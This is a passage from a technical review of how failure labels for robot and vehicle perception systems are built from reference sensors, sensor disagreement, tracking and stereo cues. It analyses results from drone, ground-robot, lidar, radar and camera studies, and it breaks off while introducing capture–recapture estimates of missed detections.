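The published precision and recall are averages over two classes, failures and successes, but the figures for failures alone can be derived from them. Without fitting, dropout had an average recall of 0.5000 and an average precision of 0.9875. A method that almost never raises an alarm gets this recall because it finds all the successes and almost none of the failures. If dropout's few alarms were all correct, its precision was 1 on failures and 1 − π on successes, where π is the prevalence of failures. Solving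 (1 + 1 − π)/2 = 0.9875 gives π = 0.025, so 2.5% of the pixels were failures. Given π, the two averages for any other method give two equations for its recall on failures and its false positive rate. The solutions also reproduce the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Test drives | Method | Failures caught | Alarms that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same district as in training | failure predictor | 80% | 27% |
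| Same district as in training | ensemble | 74% | 34% |
| Same district as in training | dropout | 67% | 19% |
| New district | failure predictor | 74% | 25% |
| New district | ensemble | 72% | 36% |
| New district | dropout | 72% | 28% |

The predictor caught more failures than the ensemble but also raised more false alarms, so the table does not show which method ranks pixels better. The predictor had the best log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the errors that occurred.

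In the new district, 4.7% of the pixels were failures. The share of correct pixels that the predictor flagged as failures rose from about 5% to 11%, while the share flagged by the ensemble rose from 4% to 6%. Averaging three predictors changed little.

The predictor is clearly faster and uses less memory. It took 17 ms per image and 17 MB of graphics memory, compared with 245 ms and 222 MB for the ensemble. At 245 ms per image, a robot can process only four images a second. An ensemble also can't be built from a base model that does not learn, like the two algorithms on the ground robot.

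A neural network that predicts another network's errors from the same images may fail on the same inputs. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the predictor has an easier task. A photograph can be too dark for estimating depth and still be easy to recognise as too dark. This argument holds for images that lack information, but it is less convincing for scenes unlike those in the training data. The extra false alarms in the new district suggest that such scenes do affect the predictor.

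### Comparing 78 flight paths

Daftry and colleagues' forest drone chose its route from a fixed library of 78 paths, each 5 m long. They selected these from 2,401 candidates to spread widely through the space ahead. In every frame, the drone estimated a depth map from its single front camera, used the map to predict which paths would hit something, and chose the best of the remaining paths.

For the data collection flights, they mounted a stereo camera next to the front camera in a 3D-printed case. They measured the exact position of one camera relative to the other so that a program could transfer the stereo depths into the front camera's view. Two copies of the planning software then ran in parallel, one on the single-camera map and one on the stereo map. If aᵢ is the verdict of the single-camera system on path i (free or blocked) and bᵢ the stereo verdict, the label of a frame is

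y = (number of paths with aᵢ = bᵢ) / 78.

The predictor's score is higher for unreliable frames, so it corresponds to 1 − y. On that reading, with a cutoff of 0.5, the predictor raises an alarm when it predicts that at least 39 of the 78 verdicts are wrong.

The data set has 60,000 forest images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, recorded at several places in summer and winter and in different light. The predictor has one network for the current image and another for the motion between frames. Motion matters because a pure rotation does not shift nearby objects relative to distant ones, so a single camera cannot infer depth from it. In test flights the predictor raised alarms during fast rotations, in overexposed images and over open ground, which was missing from the training data. The drone carried no reference sensor on these flights, so nobody could check which alarms were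 right.

In the test on recorded images, Daftry and colleagues sorted the images by predicted reliability, discarded the least reliable ones, and calculated the mean depth error of the rest in metres. The predictor had learned how often the paths were judged correctly, which does not always match depth error, because a large error on a distant tree does not affect any 5 m path.

The flights are the more relevant test. An intervention is when the pilot has to take over to prevent a crash. In *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), the drone flew about 580 m on average between interventions at 1.5 m/s without a predictor, and 1,000 m with one. *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight* (Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert, 2017) added a model that chooses between four evasive manoeuvres, and the average rose to more than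 1,200 m. The three figures come from separate series of flights, and the forest was denser in the last series.

Part of the gain comes from the evasive manoeuvres rather than the predictor. Perception recovered after 43% of the alarms when a manoeuvre was chosen at random, and after 66% when the model chose it.

To train that model, Saxena and colleagues carried the drone through the forest by hand for 20 km, and the predictor raised an alarm 825 times, or once every 24 m. Without a predictor, the drone had needed the pilot only once every 580 m. The conditions differ, but most of the alarms probably did not precede a crash. Some will have been false, and others will have been correct by the label's definition but harmless, because the label covers all 78 paths and the drone flies only one.

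### A label on a patch or on a plan

The label from the flight paths, a plan-agreement label, counts only errors that affect the planner. If the drone misjudges the distance to a tree 15 m ahead, the results for the 5 m paths don't change and the frame counts as a success, whereas a depth label with a fixed threshold would record a failure. But if the drone misplaces a single branch right in front of it, the results for dozens of paths can change.

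The plan-agreement label does not distinguish missed obstacles from false ones. Suppose a tree close on the left blocks 8 of the 78 paths. One depth map omits the tree, so all 78 paths look free. Another shows the tree correctly but adds a nonexistent one on the right, which blocks 8 free paths. Each map classifies 70 of the 78 paths correctly, so both frames have the label 0.90, although the first error can cause a crash and the second leads to a detour. Daftry and colleagues describe this difference and add that it is hard even to write down a training objective that penalises fatal errors more heavily.

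For the labels, a simple remedy is to count only the blocked paths that the base model declared free:

m = (blocked paths declared free) / (blocked paths).

This gives 8/8 for the map without the tree and 0/8 for the map with an extra tree. The ground robot's four classes make the same distinction for each patch of floor.

A patch label also records where the error is, so a planner can route the robot around the part of the floor that stereo misjudges. The drone's predictor indicated only that something in the image was unreliable, so the drone had to evade. But a patch label gives equal weight to an error in the robot's path and one in a corner it will never visit.

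Plan-agreement labels depend on the planner, so a new library of paths requires new labels even if the depth estimation stays the same. The floor labels don't involve a plan, because the algorithm in the 2019 paper compares individual points, although the abstract mentions diverging plans. A program can recompute either kind of label if the recordings include the raw data from both sensors.

A robot can also learn from both depth-camera labels and operator interventions. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) first trained a patch predictor on labels from a depth camera. They then trained a second model to predict navigation failures, such as collisions or getting stuck, using only the patches the first model marked as likely errors. The second model's labels came from an operator who intervened when the robot failed, which is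 rare. For comparison, they trained a network on the same failures using whole images.

Both models did about equally well in their training environment, but the model with the patch predictor was clearly better in a new one. Presumably, the network that took whole images as input had learned the appearance of the places where the robot had failed. The patch predictor removes most of the scenery before the image reaches the second model, so a few navigation failures are enough to learn from. On 100 simulated trips through an unfamiliar environment, the robot completed 97, compared with 83 for a planner that only kept a record of where it had failed before.

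### Where the depth sensor is wrong or blind

The Kinect detects its own infrared light, and strong sunlight drowns it out. Rabiee and Biswas could therefore collect labels indoors, but outdoors only when there was little sun. Glare was one of the two main causes of stereo errors, and Saxena and colleagues observed that most alarms on their drone came from bad lighting. This means a predictor trained on Kinect labels gets few examples of the lighting that causes many of the failures.

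*Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab, 2026) measures how much depth an indoor robot loses to polished floors and glass doors. The robot's depth camera measures how long infrared light takes to return. On a 410-second drive along a university corridor, an average of 45% of the pixels had no valid depth. In the worst segment, which had 459 frames, the average was 78%. These figures include pixels that the camera placed more than 5 m away, so not all of the invalid pixels are due to reflections.

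How such gaps affect the labels depends on how the program treats them. If it skips pixels without depth, the training data lack the reflective surfaces that stereo also has trouble with. If it treats them as free space, some labels become wrong. In the 2019 algorithm, the Kinect check returns only free or not free, with no separate result for a missing measurement. A glass door that returns no depth then looks like an open doorway. If stereo detects the door, the label is a false positive although stereo was right. If stereo misses it too, which is a common-mode failure, the label is a true negative, and a dangerous error enters the training data as a success.

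Pushparaju and colleagues show how much an incomplete reference can distort an evaluation. They filled the gaps in their camera's depth with estimates from a neural network and compared the resulting obstacle map with one built from the sensors alone. They counted extra obstacles as false positives. Of these, 34.6% lay in regions where the sensor had measured nothing, and 49.3% were obstacles that the network had invented in free space. So for about a third of the false positives, the reference can't show whether the network was wrong.

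**Calibration and timing.** A program can compare two sensors' readings only if it knows the sensors' relative position and orientation and when each frame was taken. If the assumed orientation of the Kinect is off by one degree, a point 3 m away shifts by about 5 cm. Timing errors are usually smaller on a slow robot. The ground robot moved at an average of 0.35 m/s. At 30 frames a second, the nearest frames of the two sensors are at most a sixtieth of a second apart, and the robot moves about 0.6 cm in that time. If it turns at 45 degrees per second, however, the same delay shifts a point 3 m away by about 4 cm.

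Each shift flips the labels in a strip along the edges of obstacles. A calibration error has the same direction in every frame, so it would produce false negatives along one side of every obstacle and false positives along the other. A predictor can learn this pattern and would then raise alarms at edges that stereo places correctly. Random timing errors are less harmful because they have no consistent direction.

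**Obstacles above the ground.** The ground robot's query points lie on the floor, and its stereo algorithm assumes that nothing hangs in the air. If the Kinect check also covers only the 10 cm around the query point, both methods classify the floor under a table as free. The label is then a true negative even if the robot is too tall to pass under the table. In the later path-planning work, any point between 15 cm above the floor and the robot's height counted as an obstacle.

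A lidar that scans a single horizontal plane has the same weakness. In recordings of a lobby with moving pedestrians, Pushparaju and colleagues found that a lidar at ankle height detected legs but not torsos or arms. Adding depth estimated from a camera image raised the number of occupied cells in the obstacle map from 957 to 2,000. If such a lidar were the reference, a base model that correctly detected an outstretched arm would get a failure label.

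The drone's reference is a stereo camera, which needs light and texture just like the camera it checks, so both may fail together when an image is overexposed. The stereo camera handles rotations well because its two lenses see the scene from different positions at the same moment.

Its accuracy also declines with distance. A stereo camera calculates depth from the shift of an object between the two images. If the matching is off by δ pixels, the depth error at distance Z is about

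ΔZ = Z²δ / (f·b),

where f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the lenses. With f = 800 pixels, b = 12 cm and an error of half a pixel, the depth is off by 13 cm at 5 m, 52 cm at 10 m and 2.1 m at 20 m. Such a camera is accurate enough to judge paths of 5 m. As a reference for a label with a 1 m threshold at 20 m, it would be useless.

### Why a few robots with the sensor are enough

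The depth sensor is needed only to produce labels. The trained predictor uses images from the ordinary camera, so a company can put the expensive sensor on a few robots, train the predictor on their recordings, and copy it to the whole fleet. Rabiee and Biswas proposed this in 2019, with 3D lidar as the ideal reference because it has a long range and works in most weather. The argument is even stronger for small drones, which cannot spare the weight and power for such sensors in everyday use.

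This works because every robot in the fleet runs the same base model. Stereo makes the same error on the same image whichever robot took it, so a label from one robot applies to all of them. A second robot with a sensor adds little unless it is in a different building, with new floors, lighting and obstacles.

The other robots need the same camera setup, though, because a camera mounted higher or with a different lens produces different images and different stereo errors. Rabiee and Biswas trained and tested on one robot, so they did not measure how much accuracy is lost when the predictor is used on another robot. Gaps in the reference data also affect the whole fleet. If the few robots with a Kinect never collect data in bright sun, no robot's predictor learns from those conditions.

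Rabiee and Biswas also describe a way to get labels without the extra sensor. A slower but more accurate program can reconstruct the scene overnight from the recorded images, and its depths serve as the reference, so every robot can supply labels. But the reconstruction uses the same images as the base model, so glare or a reflection on a wet floor can cause errors in both.

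## Disagreement between cameras, lidar and radar on road vehicles

The ground robot and the drone carried an extra depth sensor to check the main one. Many test vehicles always carry cameras, lidar and radar, and running a separate detector on each sensor's data allows comparisons on every drive. If one detector reports an object and another doesn't, that suggests one of them failed, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

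### Both, camera only, lidar only or neither

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same scenes and recorded which of the two found each object that human annotators had marked. On nuScenes, the camera detector has an mAP of 55.0% and the lidar detector 65.5%. The resulting database covers about 0.4 million objects from the nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo driving datasets.

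An object counts as found if the footprint of a detection, viewed from above, overlaps that of the human-labeled box with an IoU above 0.3. Each object is then classed as found by both camera and lidar, by camera only, by lidar only or by neither.

This rule is stricter for small objects than for large ones. A footprint can shift by up to 54% of its length before the IoU drops below 0.3, so a detection of a 4.5 m car can be 2.4 m off and still count. For a pedestrian with a 60 cm footprint, the limit is 32 cm. Cameras estimate distance poorly, so the camera detector probably found some of the pedestrians recorded as missed but placed them half a metre too far away.

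The table gives the results for the 187,544 objects from nuScenes. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the share of the camera detector's misses that the lidar detector found.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera misses found by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 46% |
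| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 48% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 36% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 27% |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 24% |

If a company had no human-drawn boxes and used the lidar detector as the reference for the camera detector, the labels would identify most of the camera's misses close to the car. Overall, 58% of the camera's misses would go unlabelled because the lidar detector misses those objects too. The share of all objects that both detectors miss is 31%, compared with about 21% if their misses were independent, so they tend to miss the same ones.

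The lidar reference would also create false failures. The camera detector finds 46.4% of all objects, and it alone finds 8.6% of all objects. Nearly one in five of its correct detections therefore has no match in the lidar output and would be wrongly labeled a false positive. For traffic cones, the share is more than one in three.

### What explains the gaps

Camera-only cases are more common for small objects. Their share is highest for cones (16.8%), bicycles (14.2%) and pedestrians (13.7%), and far lower for cars and trucks. The share peaks between 10 and 30 m, where a small object returns few laser points but still covers enough pixels for the camera detector.

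The number of laser points on an object falls with the square of its distance, because the beams spread both sideways and vertically. An object that returns 75 points at 10 m returns about 3 at 50 m. For cones and pedestrians with fewer than five points, the camera detector alone succeeded in 54% to 67% of cases. Both detectors failed on 91% of objects that had fewer than five points and were more than 50 m away.

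Cao and colleagues also trained a model to predict an object's state from its attributes, and calculated how much each attribute contributed at different distances. The number of lidar points mattered most within 10 m, the object's class from 10 to 30 m, its size from 30 to 50 m, and its distance beyond 50 m.

The model included occlusion as a visibility level. The interaction between visibility and class was about a third as strong as the one between distance and the number of lidar points. A parked van that half hides a pedestrian also blocks laser beams, so the point count probably already reflects much of the effect of occlusion.

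The gap between the detectors also varied with direction. The lidar detector's recall was 7 percentage points higher than the camera detector's in front of the vehicle and 20 points higher behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect the larger gap comes from the rear camera, which has a wider lens in nuScenes. The analysis omits weather and lighting because it explains differences between individual objects, and those conditions vary by scene.

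These figures are for two particular detectors. Cao and colleagues also tried two weaker camera detectors. With the weakest (29.8% mAP), 6.4% of pedestrians were camera-only cases, compared with 13.7% with the strongest. Pedestrians had more camera-only cases than cars with every detector, and also on KITTI and Waymo. A better camera detector finds more objects that the lidar detector misses, so using the lidar detections as ground truth produces worse labels as the camera detector improves.

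### Deciding which sensor is wrong

If the camera detector reports a pedestrian and the lidar detector reports nothing, either the lidar detector missed a person or the camera detector reported one who wasn't there. The recorded disagreement alone is not enough to tell which detector was wrong.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, treat this as a problem of fault diagnosis. They assume that a comparison passes if both outputs are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, it can go either way, since two detectors can make the same error. Under these assumptions, a program can be sure of identifying up to κ wrong outputs among N only if

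κ ≤ (N − 1)/2,

and only if it compares enough of the outputs with each other. For two sensors κ is 0. For three it is 1, because a single wrong output disagrees with both of the others, which agree with each other.

The simplest rule is to treat the lidar as correct when the sensors disagree. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a check that raised an alarm whenever camera and lidar detections on nuScenes disagreed. The researchers inspected 50 alarms by hand, and 49 were real errors. They then retrained the camera detector on boxes from the lidar detector, without human labels, and its mAP rose from 10.6% to 14.1%.

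That camera detector was very weak. With the stronger pair of detectors in the study by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector was right in 72% of the disagreements about real objects, including 89% of those about trucks but only 46% of those about cones. Cao and colleagues did not count detections of objects that were not there, so their data do not show how often a camera-only detection is false.

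Antonante and colleagues tested a trust order with more than two sensors, using a driving simulator and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Every 0.3 seconds, a program compared the objects detected by camera, lidar, radar and the fusion of all three, two sources at a time. The simulator provided the ground truth.

When a comparison failed, one rule marked both sides as faulty, and it classified 84.9% of the possible faults correctly. Another rule ranked the sources from most to least trusted (radar, fused output, lidar, camera) and marked only the lower-ranked side as faulty, which gave 92.4%. A probabilistic model trained on the simulator's ground truth reached 93.3%, slightly better than the fixed ranking, which needed no training. However, the designers chose the ranking for this simulated car, and radar would be a doubtful first choice on a real one.

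**Majority vote.** *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring software that runs several perception models side by side. The software first calculates a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions, and ignores objects outside that zone. This avoids alarms about distant objects and areas that only one sensor covers.

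A majority of the models must confirm every object inside the zone. The software compares class, distance and box size, using tolerances from a hazard analysis. If a model deviates too far, the software excludes its output, can trigger an emergency stop, and saves the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs. The excluded output could serve as a failure example.

Aslam and colleagues tested this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, using only one camera model and one lidar model, so no majority was possible. They put a box on the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, and the lidar model assigned it no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the conflict and triggered an emergency stop.

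It is hard to say which model failed, because the camera model was wrong about the truck, but the lidar model reported no object when something was blocking the road. Labeling by object class would count this as a camera model failure, while labeling by missed obstacles would count it as a lidar model failure. The test covers a single scene, so it does not measure the rate of correct stops or false alarms.

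The safe zone also grows with speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h and 64 m from 100 km/h. In the data from Cao and colleagues, both detectors missed 58% of the objects more than 50 m away. On a fast road, finding no conflict at the far end of the zone is therefore weak evidence that the road is clear.

A majority can also be wrong. In one simulation by Antonante and colleagues, the radar detected a deer crossing the road but the camera and lidar detectors did not, so a majority vote would have declared the road clear. Their probabilistic model attributed the failure to the camera and raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. When the deer left the radar's field of view, none of the detectors reported it, so they no longer disagreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

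**Measuring each sensor with human-drawn boxes.** If people have drawn boxes on a small part of the data, a program can calculate how often each detector finds an object in a given situation and use these rates to judge disagreements in the rest. Cao and colleagues built a map of these rates for the camera and lidar detectors. It estimates each detector's recall from distance, direction and lidar point density, all of which are known while driving.

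They added the map to four existing detectors that combine camera and lidar data, so that each would rely more on the sensor that usually does better at a given place. The mAP rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. Because the map describes the average case, as a source of failure labels it can give only a probability that the camera is at fault in a particular disagreement.

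When sensors disagree, past frames may also help show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones and attributing the error to the sensor that deviates more from the prediction. Engineers can also corrupt one sensor's data on purpose, so that they know in advance which sensor is at fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit that provides 94 such faults for camera, lidar and radar and records what was altered in each frame. It is meant to make up for the shortage of public data with labelled sensor faults. A predictor trained on artificial faults may not recognise natural ones.

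### Asking a human: 20,350 lidar frames

Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation*, left the decision to people. Their task was to divide the points of a lidar scan into static and moving ones. Both models used the same lidar but had learned in different ways:

- The model under test learned from human labels which points belong to cars, people or buildings, and which of them are moving.
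- The second model learned from unlabelled scans to predict how each point moves between one scan and the next. A program then subtracted the vehicle's own motion, grouped neighbouring points, and classified a group as moving if it was faster than 4 km/h and its points moved consistently.

The program compared the two answers point by point on 20,350 frames from KITTI recordings not used for training. KITTI's lidar scans ten times a second, so this is about 34 minutes of driving. The answers agreed on about 95% of the points.

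The researchers then reviewed the frames by hand, projecting the lidar points onto the camera image and using the neighbouring frames to see whether an object was really moving. The model under test had classified a moving cyclist and several walking pedestrians as static, and a parked car as moving. The second model classified too many objects as moving when the vehicle turned or drove over a speed bump, and it often classified fast oncoming cars on the motorway as static.

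Sometimes both models were wrong in the same way. In one scene, both classified two walking pedestrians as static, and in another, both classified a parked car as moving. The researchers found these cases only because they looked at whole frames. If they had checked only the 5% of points where the models disagreed, as they recommend for larger datasets, the pedestrians would have entered the training data as successes.

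Bogdoll and colleagues describe such cases as rare but do not count them. The 95% agreement does not establish that they are rare, because most of the agreeing points are static. Pedestrians make up a tiny share of the points in a scan, so two models could agree on 95% of all points and still be wrong about many of the same pedestrians.

A second test measured how well disagreements identify unusual objects, such as traffic barriers or strange vehicles. On 1,412 lidar frames with such objects labelled, precision averaged 13.2% and recall 26.2%. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because an unusual object is not a failure if the model classifies it correctly. Also, the second model handled only points less than 25 m away and visible in the front camera, but the test counted all the others as misses.

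### Radar detections checked against lidar and cameras

Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in bad weather. It also produces many detections where there is no object. These come from noise, from the road surface, and from waves that bounce off a wall or guardrail on the way to or from an object, which makes the object appear in the wrong place. Engineers call these misplaced detections ghosts.

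Isele, Schilling and colleagues (2020), in *Radar Artifact Labeling Framework (RALF)*, used lidar and cameras as the reference to label each radar detection as a real reflection or an artifact. They recorded eleven drives at less than 10 km/h, including car parks and residential streets. For each radar detection, the program works as follows:

1. It finds the nearest lidar points and calculates their average distance d from the detection, scaled by the measurement uncertainty of the sensors.
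2. It converts d into a plausibility, exp(−βd), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a detection far from any lidar point.
3. Close to the car, where the roof-mounted lidar is blind, it uses depths estimated from the camera images instead.
4. It checks whether the radar detected something at the same place in earlier and later scans, which gives a second plausibility.
5. It combines the two and labels the detection as real if

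(α·w_optical + (1 − α)·w_tracking) / γ > w₀.

The factor γ lowers the score in directions where the radar measures less accurately because of its position behind the bumper. The weight α determines how much the program relies on the other sensors. A radar detection needs lidar or camera support when α = 1 but only has to recur when α = 0, and in the latter case reflections from inside a building can count as real.

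People then corrected the labels of all 3.29 million detections. Comparing the program's labels with the corrected ones gives these counts:

| After correction | Program: real | Program: artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Real reflection | 430,418 | 268,869 |
| Artifact | 157,076 | 2,432,440 |

(The paper's own table puts the largest count under real reflections, which contradicts its class totals, so the two headings presumably belong the other way round.)

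Isele and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.3%. A program that labelled everything an artifact would reach about 78%. If the radar is treated as the base model and its artifacts as failures, the labels have a false alarm rate of 38%, because the program rejected 268,869 of the 699,287 real reflections. The miss rate is 6%. A predictor trained on these labels would learn from many correct radar detections marked as failures, most likely those from objects that lidar and cameras cover badly.

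The corrected labels are not fully independent ground truth, because the people who made them started from the program's answers and looked at the same lidar and camera data. They also treated every reflection from inside a building as an artifact, even if something there had really reflected the wave.

Raw radar data would be a far worse reference for a camera. In these drives, 78% of the radar detections were artifacts, so a program that treated each one as an object would mostly record camera misses that never happened. The radar in Apollo has its own detector, which reports whole objects and filters out many of these artifacts.

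Radar ghosts are hard to filter out. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), a network trained on labelled ghosts detected them with about 53% precision and 56% recall. Some of its false positives came from reflections with an additional bounce, which the dataset did not label.

### Blind spots that turn into wrong labels

Radar has poor angular resolution. At a distance of 50 m, a radar with a resolution of 4 degrees cannot distinguish two objects less than 3.5 m apart, so two pedestrians side by side produce one detection. Antonante and colleagues tested for missed objects in Apollo by comparing the number of objects that each sensor detected. If the camera correctly detects two pedestrians and the radar detects one, this test fails. It passes if the camera detector misses a pedestrian and falsely detects a car in the same frame, because the total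 count is unchanged.

Smooth surfaces reflect radar waves away from the sensor, much as a mirror does, so a car's side can be almost invisible to radar while lidar measures it well. *Bootstrapping Autonomous Driving Radars with Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites this and poor alignment between sensors as reasons why labels transferred from lidar or cameras lead to false and missed radar detections.

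Cameras need light, but a lidar supplies its own, so it is a good reference for a camera at night. When the camera is the reference, a dark image makes correct lidar or radar detections look false. Isele and colleagues list darkness and lens flare among the causes of wrong labels in their program. Fog has a similar effect. *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) found that labels for radar points placed objects more accurately when they were made from cameras and radar together than from cameras alone, especially in heavy fog.

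Timing differences between sensors cause larger position errors in fast traffic. If two sensors record 50 milliseconds apart, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h moves 1.4 m in between. Unless the program corrects for this motion, the two boxes around a 2.1 m motorcycle at that speed have an IoU of only 0.2, and two perfect detectors appear to disagree.

Cleaning the labels can also hide failures. People can hardly recognise vehicles from radar points alone, so *NVRadarNet* (2022) transferred boxes that people had drawn on lidar data to the radar data. It then deleted the boxes of all vehicles within 70 m that had fewer than four radar detections. This makes sense for training, because a radar detector can learn little from an object with so few detections. But if the same boxes were used to produce failure labels, they would leave out the vehicles that a radar detector is most likely to miss.

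## Missed cars found by tracking and by a second camera

Cameras can supply failure labels without lidar or radar, because the cameras on a moving car capture the same objects many times. A detector often finds a car in one image and misses it in a nearly identical one. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) built a system that searches for these contradictions by comparing the detector's output on an image with its output on earlier frames (the temporal cue) and on the other image of a stereo pair (the stereo cue).

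The system looks only for missed objects. A test driver notices a false detection because the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily, but nobody on board notices when the detector loses a parked car for half a second. The detectors also produced far more misses than false detections. All the experiments concern cars.

### A track without a detection

For each new frame, the temporal cue works as follows:

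1. The detector outputs its boxes, and a program discards those below a confidence cutoff.
2. A tracker takes the cars it has followed up to the previous frame and searches the new frame for the same patches of image.
3. The program pairs tracks with detections so that the overlap is as large as possible. It allows a pair only if the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. Each track left without a partner becomes a suspected miss, located where the tracker put its box.

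The tracker can succeed where the detector fails because it only has to find a patch from the last frame that has moved slightly, which is easier than recognising a car.

A track can also have no matching detection when the detector has made no mistake. The car may have driven out of the picture or behind a truck. *CrossTracker* (2024) also has to resolve this ambiguity when it combines camera and lidar tracks. The tracker may have drifted, so that its box no longer overlaps enough with a correct detection. Two tracks may follow the same car, so only one can match the detection. Or the track may have started from a false detection that the detector correctly did not repeat.

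### Shifting boxes from the right image to the left

An object at distance Z appears further right in the left image of a stereo camera than in the right one, by a shift called the disparity:

d = f·b / Z.

With a focal length f of 700 pixels and the lenses b = 0.5 m apart, the disparity is 35 pixels at 10 m and 7 pixels at 50 m.

A standard matching algorithm calculates the disparity of every pixel. The system then shifts each box detected in the right image into the left image by the median disparity inside the box. If no detection in the left image matches the shifted box, the system flags a possible miss there.

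A minority of wrong pixels has little effect on the median, but the median fails when something else fills most of the box. Suppose a car at 50 m is mostly hidden by one at 10 m. The program moves its box by 35 pixels instead of 7, which is 28 pixels too far. Seen from behind, a car 1.8 m wide covers only 25 pixels at that distance, so the shifted box no longer overlaps it. The system then flags a possible miss even if the detector found the car in both images. The two images can also disagree because an object visible from the right camera is hidden from the left one, or because a false detection appears in only one image.

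### A filter trained in simulation

Because of these errors, a second stage decides which suspicions to keep. It is a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees, here 30. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained separate forests for the temporal and stereo cues. Each suspicion has 11 features:

- the horizontal and vertical position of its box, and its width and height (four features);
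- its confidence (one feature);
- the number of detections that overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence (three features);
- the same three quantities for other tracks or shifted boxes that overlap it.

The temporal cue adds track length as a twelfth feature, but this feature mattered little. The most useful features for this cue were the overlap and confidence of neighbouring tracks, followed by the position and size of the box. None of the features depends on image content, which probably helps the forest work with cameras it was not trained on.

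The forest also needs labels, which came from simulation. Ramanagopal and colleagues used a video-game engine to produce 104 driving sequences with 80,655 pairs of stereo images, recorded at 10 frames a second. The engine supplies the true position of every car, so a program could check whether each suspected miss was real. The researchers trained the forests on suspected misses from 12 sequences and used the other 92 for testing. The detectors had been trained on separate images from the same simulated world.

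The system can therefore label real drives without human help, but only because it applies what it learned from perfect labels in a game. The tracker had also trained on the same 12 sequences, so it probably made fewer mistakes there than on new drives. As a result, the forest may have trained on too few of the false alarms that it later had to reject.

### How many suspicions were real

Ramanagopal and colleagues tested the detectors SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC. The detectors' average precision was 0.50, 0.66 and 0.80 on the simulated test drives, and 0.45, 0.54 and 0.68 on KITTI, where they had to place boxes more exactly. No component of the system had trained on KITTI. The table shows the average precision of the error labels, before and after the forest.

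| Detector | Cue | KITTI, raw | KITTI, filtered | Simulation, raw | Simulation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | temporal | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| SSD | stereo | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | temporal | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Faster R-CNN | stereo | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| RRC | temporal | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| RRC | stereo | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

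The raw method treats every suspected miss as an error and does not rank them, so its average precision should equal the share of suspected misses that are real. With RRC and the temporal cue on KITTI, 87% of the unmatched tracks were missed cars, but with SSD in simulation, fewer than half were.

Raw disagreement becomes more reliable as the detector improves, except for the stereo cue on KITTI, where the share falls from 0.59 with SSD to 0.54 with Faster R-CNN. Reliability probably improves because a better detector makes fewer false detections, so fewer tracks and shifted boxes start from them. The forest helps most when the detector is weak, and a team with a strong detector could almost do without it. However, the pattern is based on only three detectors, and Faster R-CNN had a confidence cutoff of 0.98 instead of the 0.5 used for the others, because it made many confident false detections.

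The results are better on KITTI than in simulation, which is unusual for a system trained in simulation. Ramanagopal and colleagues attribute this to the many small and heavily occluded cars in the simulated data, since the KITTI evaluation ignores such cars.

As a further check, they added the identified misses to each detector's output on KITTI and recomputed the F1 score. It rose from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN, and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. The added boxes must have contained many real cars, though they improved Faster R-CNN's score only slightly.

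The average precision in the table is computed only over suspected misses. If neither a track nor a shifted box indicates a missed car, the forest never evaluates it, so the miss does not lower the score. A system that flagged only 3 of 100 missed cars, with no false alarms, would score 1.

### Estimating the misses that neither cue found

On KITTI with RRC, the temporal cue identified 1,335 misses after filtering, and the stereo cue identified 1,509. Only 493 appeared in both sets, so together the cues found 1,335 + 1,509 − 493 = 2,351 different misses. The small overlap suggests there are many more misses that neither cue found.

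Ecologists use such overlaps to count animals, a method known as capture–recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to two people who search the same literature. If A finds N_A items, B finds N_B, and N_AB items appear in both lists, the total is about

N ≈ N_A · N_B / N_AB.

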